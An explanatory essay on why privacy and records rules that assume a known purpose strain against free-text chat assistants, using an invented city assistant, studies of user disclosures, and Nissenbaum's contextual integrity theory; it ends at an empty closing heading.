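# General-purpose chat assistants and rules that depend on a known purpose

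## Rules built on knowing the data in advance

A general-purpose chat assistant is a conversational AI system that accepts free text on any subject. ChatGPT is the best known. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the finished assistant, and the deployer is the organisation that makes it available to users, such as a bank, hospital or town hall. Data protection law governs what a deployer does with information about people, and separate rules cover medical records, payment cards, the papers of public bodies and software that gives medical advice. Many of these are purpose-bound rules, meaning legal or industry rules whose application depends on who collects data, what kind of data it is, or what it is for. Such rules rely on somebody having settled those points in advance, and nobody can settle all of them for an assistant that anyone can ask anything.

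### The form and the text box

The older arrangement works best for web forms, where the organisation chooses the fields and information that has no field mostly stays out. *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of a bookshop whose order form requires every customer's date of birth, phone number and address. A shop that takes payment upfront normally needs neither the date of birth nor the phone number, and a buyer of e-books doesn't need to give an address, so the owner makes two forms, one with an address field and one without. That is a large part of the legal work, and the owner has done it before the first customer orders. Because the shop doesn't collect dates of birth, nobody has to decide who may look at them or when to delete them.

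The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires an organisation to build in safeguards before it starts to process personal data. The organisation's systems must also, by default, limit how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and how many people can see it.

A chat assistant's text box has no fields that a company could remove to collect less data. Suppose the bookshop adds an assistant to its site. A customer asking where her parcel is may mention that the book is about living with bipolar disorder and that she would like it before Friday's hospital appointment. The shop then has health information it did not ask for. Chat may also make such disclosures more likely. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of AI developers' privacy policies, states that people reveal more personal information in conversation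 than in a search box, but for this it relies on work from 2018, which predates today's assistants.

The contrast is one of degree, since many forms end in a box for comments and town halls have always opened letters without knowing what was in them. But a clerk read each letter and decided where it should go. An assistant replies to a message, and very often stores both the message and the reply, before any employee has seen them.

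### What the rules attach to

Rules that depend on a known purpose apply based on one of four things: the actor, the kind of data, the function of a document, or the declared use of a product.

Whether HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, covers health information depends on who holds it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), the law's Privacy Rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, care providers who carry out certain transactions electronically, and contractors who handle health data for any of these. Identifiable health information counts as protected health information only when one of them holds it, so the same sentence about a diagnosis can be covered in a clinic's files but not in a shop's. If a clinic lawfully passes the sentence to an organization outside HIPAA, the Rule generally no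 longer covers it there.

The GDPR also assigns duties by role. Most fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to handle personal data, and fewer on a processor, which handles them on the controller's behalf. Its stricter protections, however, depend on the kind of data. Handling special category data, such as data on health, religion, politics or sexual life, requires a justification beyond the ordinary one. The information must also relate to an identifiable person. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chatbot for stroke survivors under EU law and contrasts two questions. Answering "What is a stroke?" takes only general knowledge, while answering "Which stroke did I have?" takes somebody's medical history. The paper also considers it prudent to assume that any chatbot handles personal data, since device addresses, timestamps and account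 details already count. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, also depends on the kind of data. It covers anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data, from supermarkets to parish councils.

Public records law classifies documents by their function. In broad terms, a message becomes an official record when a public body makes or receives it in the course of its business, whatever the medium. The body must then keep it for a fixed period and may have to show it to people who ask. A complaint about a water bill can be a record whether it comes by post or by chat.

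Declared use is the oddest of the four, because the law can treat two identical objects differently. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden popsicle stick, which is a food accessory but becomes a medical device if a manufacturer offers it for examining mouths. The same applies to software, and their summary of the EU's device classes lists general-purpose chatbots as software with no medical purpose. US law is similar. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) notes that many general-purpose chatbots fall outside device regulation although people use them for emotional support. Much in the EU's AI Act also depends on a system's "intended purpose". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes the Act's definition, which is based on the use the provider specifies in its own documents.

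Each of these rules comes with homework that the organisation is supposed to finish before data arrive.

| Rule | Attaches to | Decisions due before data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Actor | Which parts of the organisation the Rule binds; contracts with outside contractors; safeguards and staff training; which uses need the patient's authorisation |
| GDPR | Kind of data, for the stricter duties | The purpose; the legal basis, with an extra ground for special category data; the notice to users; which data are necessary; who has access; when to delete |
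| PCI DSS | Kind of data | Which systems card numbers pass through; who can reach them; how long to keep them, if at all |
| Records law | Function of the document | Which documents count as records; how long to keep each class; how to answer requests to see them |
| Medical device law and the AI Act | Declared use | What the product is for; the risk class that follows; the evidence and documentation for that class |

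Notice, legal basis and minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose needs) are mainly GDPR requirements. The GDPR, PCI DSS and records law all cover access and retention. Their retention rules can conflict, because the GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep data, while records law sets a minimum period before it may delete them. When an organisation collects data through a form, it can resolve such conflicts field by field.

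Free-text input causes the most difficulty for rules that depend on the kind of data or the function of a document. An organisation knows in advance whether it is a hospital, and a manufacturer can declare a use on the first day, but neither can know whether the next message will contain a diagnosis or a card number, or amount to a formal complaint. Rules based on declared use are easier to apply at the outset, but users can ignore the declaration. Marsfeldt and colleagues think that occasional replies outside a chatbot's stated role do not change its legal status, though a repeated mismatch may lead regulators to reconsider it.

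### Where purpose limitation came from

Much of the preparation in the GDPR row depends on its first item, the purpose. Purpose limitation is the data protection principle that organisations should collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. It dates from the first public alarm about computer data banks. In 1973 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, adopted a resolution on private data banks. It called for stored information to be relevant to the purpose of storage and barred other uses without proper authorisation.

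In the same year, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, an advisory committee report from the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, proposed five principles of fair information practice. One was that people must be able to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The committee also wanted every organisation with such a system to publish a yearly notice stating the system's purposes, the categories of data in it, the sources of the data and how long they would be kept. The notice for a new system was to appear early enough for the people affected to comment, which assumes that the operator can list these details in advance.

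International texts soon made the timing explicit. In 1980 the OECD, whose members include most of the world's wealthy states, adopted privacy guidelines. Paragraph 9, in the text of the OECD (2013), requires an organisation to specify its purposes no later than when it collects the data. Any other use must be compatible with the original purpose, or have the person's consent or the authority of law. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), usually known as Convention 108, defines the controller of a file as the body with the legal power to decide the file's purpose, which categories of personal data it should store, and which operations to carry out on them. A town hall with a text box still decides the purpose and the operations, but the residents who type into it have a large share in deciding which categories of data it stores.

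The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 added that purposes must be explicit, and the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) kept the principle almost word for word. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, is the fullest account of why the principle matters. In the Working Party's analysis, the purpose determines which data are relevant and how long an organisation may keep them, so the organisation has to set the purpose first.

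Critics had been saying for years that this was out of date. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (2022) argues that the OECD principles suit a simpler time, when organisations collected data from individuals and stored it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, report that most writers on big data found purpose limitation incompatible with it, because the promise of big data lay in unexpected findings. Legislators kept the principle despite this objection, which *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes as a political choice in favour of privacy. The OECD's 2013 revision likewise reaffirmed all eight of its basic principles. But the dispute over big data was about what happens to data after collection. With a text box, the uncertainty begins at collection, the one stage the drafters of 1980 thought they could rely on.

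### A city's assistant

An invented example makes it easier to see what this means for a deployer. A city puts a general-purpose assistant on its website to answer residents' enquiries about rubbish collection, parking, permits and water bills. It handles 50,000 conversations a month. Suppose that 3% of them contain health details and 0.2% contain a card number. That is 1,500 conversations with health details and 100 with card numbers every month, or about fifty a day and three a day. One of them contains this message:

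"My son's insulin ran out; can I pay the water bill with card 4111 1111 1111 1111?"

(Payment companies publish this card number for testing, and no customer holds it.) The message involves health, payment and records rules at once, because it reveals a child's illness, contains a full card number and reaches a public body as part of its business with a resident.

None of this would have come up on the city's payment page. The card number would have gone into its own field, perhaps one run by a payment company so that the city never sees the number, and there is no field for information about the son. Discarding the mention of insulin as irrelevant could be a mistake, because some utilities make allowances for households with a medical need, and a parent choosing between medicine and water may be asking for one. Nobody could have settled whether the insulin mattered when the city bought the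 assistant, so a person or a piece of software has to decide when the message arrives.

In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) come close to claiming that purpose-bound governance collapses once people can type whatever they like. They argue that privacy law assumes one can tell with reasonable precision when an obligation arises and whom it binds, and that AI upsets this assumption at every stage. Their case rests on legal argument and a hypothetical example. Most of it concerns what models retain from training and how information later travels between companies, so it bears only indirectly on what happens when a user types a message. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier go further in one respect, calling data protection law "hardly effective" against data-driven AI. However, they attribute this partly to weak enforcement, and the law still applies even when nobody enforces it.

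The claim has a strong form and a weak form, and people switch between them. In the strong form, the rules no longer apply to an organisation that cannot say what it will receive or why. In the weak form, the rules apply to every message, but the organisation cannot settle in advance how it will comply and has to keep deciding for as long as the assistant runs. If the strong form is right, the city needs new legislation. If only the weak form is right, it needs better filters, staff who know what to do with the fifty messages a day, and a way to show an auditor that the arrangement works.

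The text of the rules counts against the strong form of the claim. A card number in a chat log is still a card number under PCI DSS. The Article 29 Working Party insisted that a controller gains no freedom by failing to state a purpose properly, because the authorities will then work out the real purpose from the facts. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, had dealt with free text in chatbots well before ChatGPT appeared. *France's CNIL Issues Chatbot Data Protection Guidance* (2021), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, reports that where users might send sensitive data unasked, the CNIL advised warning them not to and purging such data immediately or regularly.

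The strong form of the claim, that the rule stops applying, is more accurate for rules that depend on declared use. Medical device law, for example, does not cover a general-purpose chatbot so long as nobody declares a medical purpose for it, even if many users ask about their symptoms.

For health details and card numbers, the weak form is much harder to answer than the strong form. On the first of the month, the city knows roughly how many sensitive conversations to expect, but not which of the 50,000 they will be. The city is supposed to make most of the decisions in the table before collection, but it cannot make some of them that early. The harm depends on how many of those decisions the city can safely make after the message arrives, and how reliably it makes them.

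## Finding out what people type

The city's 3% and 0.2% are assumptions, and a deployer seldom has anything better before launch. Published studies of real conversations can improve the guess, but each one counts something different. Researchers have classed everything from patient numbers to enthusiasm for a television series as sensitive content.

### Rates in real conversations

The best recent figures come from *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their whole ChatGPT histories in February 2026. A language model read the users' messages and graded each conversation from 1 (no personal health information) to 5 (patient numbers, or stigmatised matters such as HIV and drug use). About 21% of conversations contained personal health information.

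Two-thirds of those conversations received only grade 2, which covers details such as diet, exercise, or the user's age and job, given as background to a health question. About 7% of all conversations received grades 3 to 5, which start at active symptoms, and about 3.6% received grade 4 or 5. Direct identifiers such as medical record numbers appeared in 632 conversations, roughly one in 280.

Some errors raise the rates and others lower them. The researchers told the model to treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a daughter asking about her father's tablets could count as a patient. Software had already removed names, phone numbers and places from the text, which probably hid some identifiers. The donors came through a crowd-work site and knew how to export their data, and more than three-quarters were under 35. In Brazil, 5.5% of conversations received one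 of the two highest grades, against 3.2% to 3.4% in the other three countries, so the average may not apply to a city elsewhere.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, drew on the same donors, so their results are not an independent check, but they cover more kinds of data. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% were flagged as containing personal information, most often about work, education or habits. Their breakdown gives shares of the flagged messages. Converted to shares of all messages, physical health comes to about 1.3%, religion to 1% and account credentials to 0.6%, or some 8,000 messages with login details. A city that had prepared only for illnesses and card numbers would not be expecting those. Users also did not grow out of sharing personal information. On average, 52% of a person's flagged messages came in the first half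 of their history.

Providers have far more data but publish less of it. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly visitors, of whom hundreds of millions asked about health and wellness. More than a million a week, or about one in 800, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures count people, but a deployer needs counts of conversations. The health figure is also based on questions, and a general question may disclose nothing about the user.

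Older studies mostly used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free use of OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to the release of their chats. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (*Trust No Bot*, 2024) examined 5,000 of the English conversations. Software detected identifying data in over 70% of these, but much of it was names, including those of characters in stories. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive topic that such software does not look for, and 4.1% concerned healthcare. Users did not have to log in, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited content.

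Newer public collections don't resolve the question. A larger WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only conversations from before September 2024 because the later traffic had huge spikes. *ShareChat* (2025) collects chats that users chose to share by link, and people presumably share few that embarrass them.

None of these samples resembles the visitors to a city's website. People who come about bin collection or bills probably mention their health less than ChatGPT users do, but they may well type card numbers more often, since many have come to pay something.

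### ShareGPT

ShareGPT began as a browser extension for sharing ChatGPT conversations. Someone scraped the shared chats into a dataset that researchers widely used to train other models. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, says the dataset should contain "little or no personal information" because ChatGPT warns users not to submit any.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, ran detection software on their version of the dataset, which held 50,496 chats from December 2022 to March 2023. The software flagged about 30,000 chats. The researchers read 200 of these and confirmed identifying data in 106 (53%). They had deliberately picked more of the heavily flagged chats, so 53% is not a rate for the whole dataset. It does show how often the software raised false alarms, for example over made-up phone numbers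 and celebrities' names.

Social security numbers and other identifying details eventually led to the dataset's withdrawal, as Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. By then copies had spread widely, and in October 2025 *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* still described a version with 70,000 conversations as freely available. Deployers can't treat a warning above the text box as evidence of what people type, and nobody can recall chat logs once they have been released.

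### What people mean to tell, and about whom

Some disclosures are deliberate, in that the user supplies a detail because the answer depends on it. Others are incidental and arrive inside something else, usually pasted text. Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying data in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, tasks that hardly sound confidential. The data may also concern the user or a third person. Zhang and colleagues found all of these combinations in their sample and interviews:

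| | About the user | About somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Test results, typed in for an explanation | A patient's drug and diagnosis, in a question about risk |
| Incidental | The user's email address and passwords, left in program code | A staff member's name and phone number, in a pasted complaint about housing |

Whether a disclosure is deliberate or incidental affects which remedies can work. A notice can make someone think twice about a deliberate disclosure, but it does little about a phone number the user forgot was in the file. Removing incidental details rarely harms the answer, but the answer is often useless without the deliberate ones. Third parties don't see the notice and may not know the conversation took place.

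In the message about the water bill, the parent deliberately included their own card number. The mention of insulin concerns a child, and the parent may have included it deliberately or incidentally. A reviewer who labels such messages needs an "unclear" category and should expect to use it often.

### Why people tell a chatbot more than a form

A chatbot can respond to one detail by asking for the next, whereas a form asks the same questions however people answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who set ChatGPT up as a therapist and gave more specific details with each round of advice. Another of the 19 people they interviewed, who had talked to a chatbot about his dead brother, said of the chatbot, "He wanted to know everything."

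Adding detail also tends to improve a chatbot's answer, whereas a longer comment on a parking permit form doesn't improve the permit. Another interviewee pasted in private details from her résumé because the advice would have been worthless without them.

Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) add a social explanation in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*. People readily fall into give-and-take with a system that converses fluently, and over repeated conversations they may come to trust it as they would a confidant. Kwesi and colleagues cite experimental work in which users disclosed more on sensitive subjects when the chatbot also disclosed things about itself. They also note that many users wrongly believe laws such as HIPAA protect what they type. Worry alone doesn't seem to stop people from sharing. Most of the 300 American users Tran and colleagues surveyed considered chats sensitive,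 yet nearly half had discussed health with ChatGPT.

However, Register and colleagues acknowledge that human-like features can make people uncomfortable and less forthcoming. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees had at some point disguised or left out details, or kept their questions general. Register and colleagues also suggest that a single chat about a basic task may differ little from using any other new digital tool. Most chats with a city's assistant fit that description, so a sense of relationship should do little to make residents disclose more. They still have reason to share details to get a better answer, and follow-up questions still prompt them to share more, though the city can control those questions. An assistant that asks residents to explain their circumstances will collect much more than one that asks for a postcode.

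### Measuring it on one's own system

Since no published rate fits, the city has to measure its own, starting with a pilot. It could put the assistant on a few pages for a month and tell visitors that staff will read some of the conversations. The notice is only fair, but it is likely to make the pilot understate the problem, because people may censor themselves more when they know they are being observed. Zhang and colleagues valued the ShareGPT data partly because its users, unaware of any observer, had probably censored themselves less. The pilot is also likely to understate the problem if no water bills go out that month.

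The city then draws a random sample from all the pilot's conversations. Picking those that contain suspicious words would produce more sensitive examples but wouldn't show how common they are. A few heavy users can dominate a sample of conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues found this with story-writing in WildChat, so they took one conversation per internet address. The city should sample conversations because it mainly wants to know its monthly workload. If it wants to know how many residents disclose something, it should sample residents instead.

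Reviewers need written categories before they start, such as health, card numbers, login details, other special category data and possible official records. For each disclosure they find, they should note whether it looks deliberate and whom it concerns. Zhang and colleagues had two people separately label the same 50 conversations, settle their disagreements and write rules. The two then tested the rules on 50 more conversations, and one person labelled the rest.

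A language model can do much of the reading. Zaman and Hoque used one with downloadable weights and ran it offline, so the conversations never went to an outside company. Two people reviewed 200 of its labels and judged 94% correct. But the 200 were drawn from across the health categories, so the check is little help in finding conversations that the model wrongly passed as harmless. The city should also read a batch of the conversations the model passed. If it reads 300 and all are harmless, up to about 1% of the conversations the model passed could still be mislabeled, which is nearly 500 a month.

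Only a few named people should have access to the sample, and it should be stored where they can't casually copy it. Removing names is sensible but doesn't make the text anonymous. Zaman and Garimella removed every message that their software flagged as an explicit self-description, then asked a model to guess facts about the users from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, where 1 is perfect. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a real passport number in WildChat even after automated cleaning. Before anyone opens the sample, the city should set a date for deleting it, and after that date keep only the counts and the labelling rules. The original conversations stay in the city's ordinary systems, where records law may require the city to keep some of them.

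A city can calculate how many conversations it needs to read. If 0.2% of conversations contain a card number, the chance that 1,000 random conversations all contain none is 0.998 to the power 1,000, or about 13.5%. So roughly one in seven cities that did everything properly would find nothing and might conclude that residents don't type card numbers, when about 100 residents do so every month.

The same calculation in reverse gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. By the usual 95% standard, this is the rate at which a sample of that size would be clean only 5% of the time. For a sample of 1,000 conversations, it is about 0.3%, or 150 conversations a month. Dividing three by the sample size gives a close approximation.

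| Conversations read | Chance of finding no card number if the true rate is 0.2% | Highest plausible rate after finding none | Conversations a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.8% | 0.6% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 150 |
| 1,500 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 50 |

Estimating how often people make a common disclosure takes much less reading than estimating a rare one. If 30 conversations in a sample of 1,000 mention health, the true rate probably lies between 2.1% and 4.3%, or 1,050 to 2,150 of 50,000 monthly conversations. That is precise enough to decide how many staff to train.

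To be more certain about rare disclosures, staff have to read more private conversations. Reading 3,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 150 hours. Card numbers have a regular format, so software can search the whole month's logs for them and staff can check the matches. A sentence about a child's insulin has no such format, so the city has to rely on the sample to find disclosures of that kind.

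## Checking whether a disclosure fits its setting

A pilot gives the city a count of conversations that mention an illness, but such a mention isn't always a problem. People tell doctors about their illnesses without losing privacy, but most would object if the same information turned up in an advertiser's database. Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, explains the difference by defining privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. The theory works well for the city's water bill message but less well for an assistant that has no setting of its own.

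### Settings and their norms

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tries to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, such as shopper cards and closed-circuit television. Older theories struggled with these cases because the contents of a shopping trolley are hardly secret. She draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that different spheres of life have their own standards of justice. She argues that each setting has two kinds of norms about information. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal there. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not of one's salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards.

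Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, describes each information flow, or transfer of information, by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent. Nissenbaum (2011) gives an example in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*. Patients expect a doctor to keep their medical information confidential, and they accept that a specialist may need to see it, but they would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold it to a marketing company.

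To judge a new practice, an evaluator identifies the setting, works out the norms that people there already follow, and compares the new flow of information with them. A practice that changes any of the five parameters provisionally counts as a violation. The evaluator then weighs it against general moral and political principles and against the purposes of the setting, such as curing the sick, and may decide that the change is an improvement. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis imagines a search engine that shares its users' search histories. The sharing is suspect by the norms of a public library, but it could pass if the company shared the histories only to put people in touch with relevant experts.

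### The water bill message

In the city's test message, a parent says that a son's insulin has run out and asks to pay the water bill by card. The message contains at least two flows, because the illness and the card number concern different people.

| Parameter | The son's illness | The card number |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The parent | The parent |
| Recipient | The city, through its assistant | The city, through its assistant |
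| Subject | The son | The parent |
| Type of information | Health | Payment |
| Transmission principle | Volunteered, perhaps to explain a late payment or ask for help | Given to pay one bill |

If the parent had sent the same words to a nurse at the boy's clinic, the mention of insulin would fit, and the nurse would probably act on it faster than anyone at the city. But the card number would break a norm of appropriateness, because nurses don't collect payment for water.

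Giving a billing clerk the card number fits the clerk's role, as long as the clerk uses it for this bill and doesn't keep a copy. It is less clear whether mentioning the illness fits. Clerks don't normally need to know about children's medicines, but people in difficulty have long explained their circumstances to clerks, and a clerk who can offer an allowance for medical need has to know about the need. If the clerk types "son diabetic" into the account notes and a debt collector reads it a year later, that breaks a norm of distribution.

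When the city passes the parent's message to the model's provider, the city becomes the sender and the provider becomes a recipient that the parent may not know about. If the provider produces a reply and keeps nothing, its role resembles that of a telephone company carrying a call. If it keeps the message to train future models, it breaks the transmission principle, because the parent gave the details to deal with a bill.

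Selling the message to an advertiser breaks the norms for both flows, and the second stage of the analysis doesn't justify it. The sale would do nothing for the water supply or household welfare, and it would make residents more guarded with the city. Nissenbaum's example of tax returns is a close parallel. In 1925 Andrew Mellon, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress that taxpayers report their income truthfully because they know the information "stops with the government". A city needs residents to have the same confidence if it wants them to admit they can't pay.

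The other parameters also matter. If a neighbour had mentioned the boy's insulin, the message would be closer to gossip. If the city had required residents to explain any illness before it would accept a late payment, the parent would have written the same words but would have had no choice.

### One box for everything

The water bill is fairly easy to analyse because residents already know how paying the council works. ChatGPT has no equivalent set of familiar norms. In one evening, someone may use the same chat box to ask about a rash, query a bank charge, complain about a sister and get help with a printer. Under a clinic's norms, the user can describe the rash fully and the recipient keeps it confidential. Help desks commonly record calls and let supervisors listen to them. Nobody else is supposed to read a diary. The user hasn't said which of these norms apply, and the software's developers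 haven't built in an answer.

Nissenbaum met the same problem with the internet, which she refuses to treat as a single setting. She advises looking for a familiar activity that serves the same function. She compares web search to library research, and concludes that search companies should keep search histories confidential and perhaps delete them promptly, as many libraries do with their records. Companies often help by calling a service a bank or a medical centre, which lets users hold it to the norms of one. Where no familiar activity fits, she would derive a rule from the purposes and values at stake. The provider of a general-purpose assistant doesn't label it as a familiar kind of service, and each user decides what to use it for.

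Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, approach the problem through context collapse, the merging of separate audiences with different expectations. Their example is the civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael, who spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television let both hear him at once. Someone typing to an assistant seems to have only one listener, so the settings that merge are mainly the user's own. Sterken and Kirkpatrick recommend that the assistant infer which norms the user has in mind, or ask.

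Follow-up questions draw out more detail, so their wording matters. If the assistant asks only whether to pass the message to the team that handles medical allowances, the parent can settle which norms apply without disclosing anything more.

Critics doubt that borrowed norms can settle much. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, argues that borrowing contradicts the theory, because norms get their authority from the setting where they developed. The choice of comparison also tends to decide the result. Libraries keep borrowing records confidential, but newspapers and the Yellow Pages are public stores of information too, and an evaluator who started from those would judge a search company much less harshly. Even a library's norms can conflict. Librarians' code required confidentiality, while the USA Patriot Act, passed after the September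 2001 attacks, let the government see records. Prégent concludes that the theory can assess a seriously disruptive technology only after new norms have settled.

Diamantis expects the same trouble in court. Google would probably describe its users as customers, or as products it offers to advertisers, and a neutral judge couldn't simply prefer the users' view that they are doing research. Diamantis thinks companies would win more of these disputes over time, because they have more money and can keep returning with a modified version of whatever they lost on. Nissenbaum concedes that sometimes nobody can find the relevant norms, but she replies that rival theories do no better in those cases.

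These objections are strong against an open assistant such as ChatGPT, where a provider that wants to keep the logs will naturally compare itself to a help desk. They are much weaker against the city's assistant. Prégent accepts comparisons within one setting, such as between paper and digital loan records in the same library, and a question about a water bill is the same request whether a resident types it or phones. The city's norms don't cover a resident using the assistant for something the council has never done, such as asking whether a child can manage on half a dose.

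### What ChatGPT users consider appropriate

If chat is becoming a setting with norms of its own, its users should have views about where their conversations may go. Tran and colleagues surveyed their 300 American ChatGPT users about this, partly by asking them to rate the sensitivity of 14 kinds of personal information. Of the participants, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than email received and a lower one than phone calls. Even so, nearly half had asked ChatGPT about health, 35% had discussed their finances with it, and 26% had used it for mental health support.

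The experiment itself used vignettes, which are short invented scenarios. In each, somebody had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with a third party. Seven features varied at random:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- the recipient's location: the US, the EU or China
- the purpose, such as training models, fighting terrorism or personalising adverts
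- which conversations the recipient got
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent or told the user about the collection
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed identifying details

Each participant rated 30 scenarios from 0 to 100 for how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them, which gave 9,000 ratings on each scale.

Participants disliked nearly all of the transfers, rating them on average 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Recipient, purpose, location and type of conversation made no significant difference to either rating, but the conditions of transfer did. Appropriateness was 4.2 points lower when users were not told about the collection than when they were asked for consent. Leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2.0 points, and not anonymising the data lowered it by 1.4. Telling users without asking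 for consent scored about as well as asking, so secrecy lowered the ratings more than lack of consent did.

The effects of the three safeguards are small, adding up to about 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. A scenario with all three, in which a US hospital used the chats to improve people's experience with AI, still scored only about 41, on the inappropriate side of the midpoint. This roughly fits Nissenbaum's criticism of consent, which is that a notice describing every information flow is too long to read, while a short one leaves out details that matter. In her view, patients sign consent forms for surgery mainly because they trust the training, licensing and professional codes behind the form.

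Tran and colleagues suggest that users apply the same baseline expectations to chatbot data whoever receives it. In Nissenbaum's terms, users would see chat as a single setting with the simple norm that what they type there stays there. Other answers in the survey support this. Participants were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history to personalise replies (63 out of 100), but unwilling to let the same history be used to raise the popularity of their social media posts (27). So the use of the data did matter to them when it determined whether the data left the chat. Tran and colleagues added these questions after registering their study plan, so the answers are weaker evidence than the experiment.

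The other explanation is that people do have norms about recipients and the vignettes couldn't detect them. The study was large enough, with margins of error of about two points, that a gap of more than three points between a hospital and an insurer would almost certainly have shown up. The scenarios are a more likely cause. All of them describe onward sharing, so if the norm is that chats shouldn't be shared at all, every recipient breaks it equally. None describes the user's original message to the chatbot, or a recipient the user chose. Treating a patient isn't among the purposes, and because the scenarios combine elements at random, some are odd, such as a hospital obtaining people's chats to personalise adverts.

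Another limit is that the analysis estimated the average effect of each feature across all the others, whereas contextual integrity makes predictions about combinations of features. For example, averaging could hide that conversations about health may belong in a hospital while conversations about work may not. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't isolate more complex flows.

The design flaws are enough to explain why the recipient made no difference, so the experiment is poor evidence that users don't care who reads their chats. It is better evidence that users object to onward sharing by default. The city shouldn't expect residents to make an exception for a public body, because a government agency scored no better than an insurer. It could learn more by asking a few hundred residents about its own data flows, including ordinary ones such as a billing clerk reading the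 message about insulin.

### When studies borrow the theory's name

Even a better survey would measure preferences, which may differ from norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) raise this complaint, among others, in *Position*. In the paper's original title, they accused researchers of "contextual integrity washing", or using the theory's name without its substance. They reviewed nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models and checked each against four tenets.

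| Tenet | Studies that kept to it | How the others departed |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 | Treated privacy as keeping data secret, sharing as little as possible, or obeying the law |
| Appropriate flows conform to norms | 0 of 9 | Used statutes, survey answers or general instructions in place of norms |
| Five parameters define a flow | 7 of 9 | Left out some or all of the parameters |
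| An ethical assessment decides whether norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 | Skipped it, or took laws and majority opinion as the answer |

The departures can change the result. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still invade that person's privacy, so a model that follows the statute perfectly can be wrong under the theory. Relying on surveys can cause the opposite error, where a model rejects a disclosure that is acceptable under the theory. American doctors have to report certain diseases to the authorities, and patients may resent it, but the reporting serves public health, one of the purposes of medicine.

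Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found that none of the nine studies controlled for the wording of the question or the order of the possible answers. Changing either may lead a language model to judge the same flow differently.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu partly answer this criticism in their own paper. They say that the departures don't make the earlier work obsolete, and that researchers may use parts of the framework to check legal compliance or measure preferences if they describe their results that way. Three of the nine studies had deliberately left the legitimacy of norms outside their scope. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin also simplified the framework in a 2016 survey, using three of its five parameters to keep the questions readable, but they said a full application needed all five.

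The remedy Shvartzshnaider and Duddu propose is harder to accept than their diagnosis. They want academics, officials and industry to deliberate about norms, and evaluators to ask who gains and who loses from a new flow of information, which social values it affects, and whether it serves the setting's own ends. Critics of the theory think reasonable people would give different answers to these questions. A researcher who must mark 1,000 test cases right or wrong needs some substitute for an agreed norm, and can fairly use one that readers can identify. Deployers should therefore ask how a vendor decided which answers were correct for its "contextual integrity score", since the standard could be a statute, a survey or the opinion of the vendor's own staff. They should ask the same about tools that rewrite users' prompts to remove unsuitable details.

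### Using the theory on a real deployment

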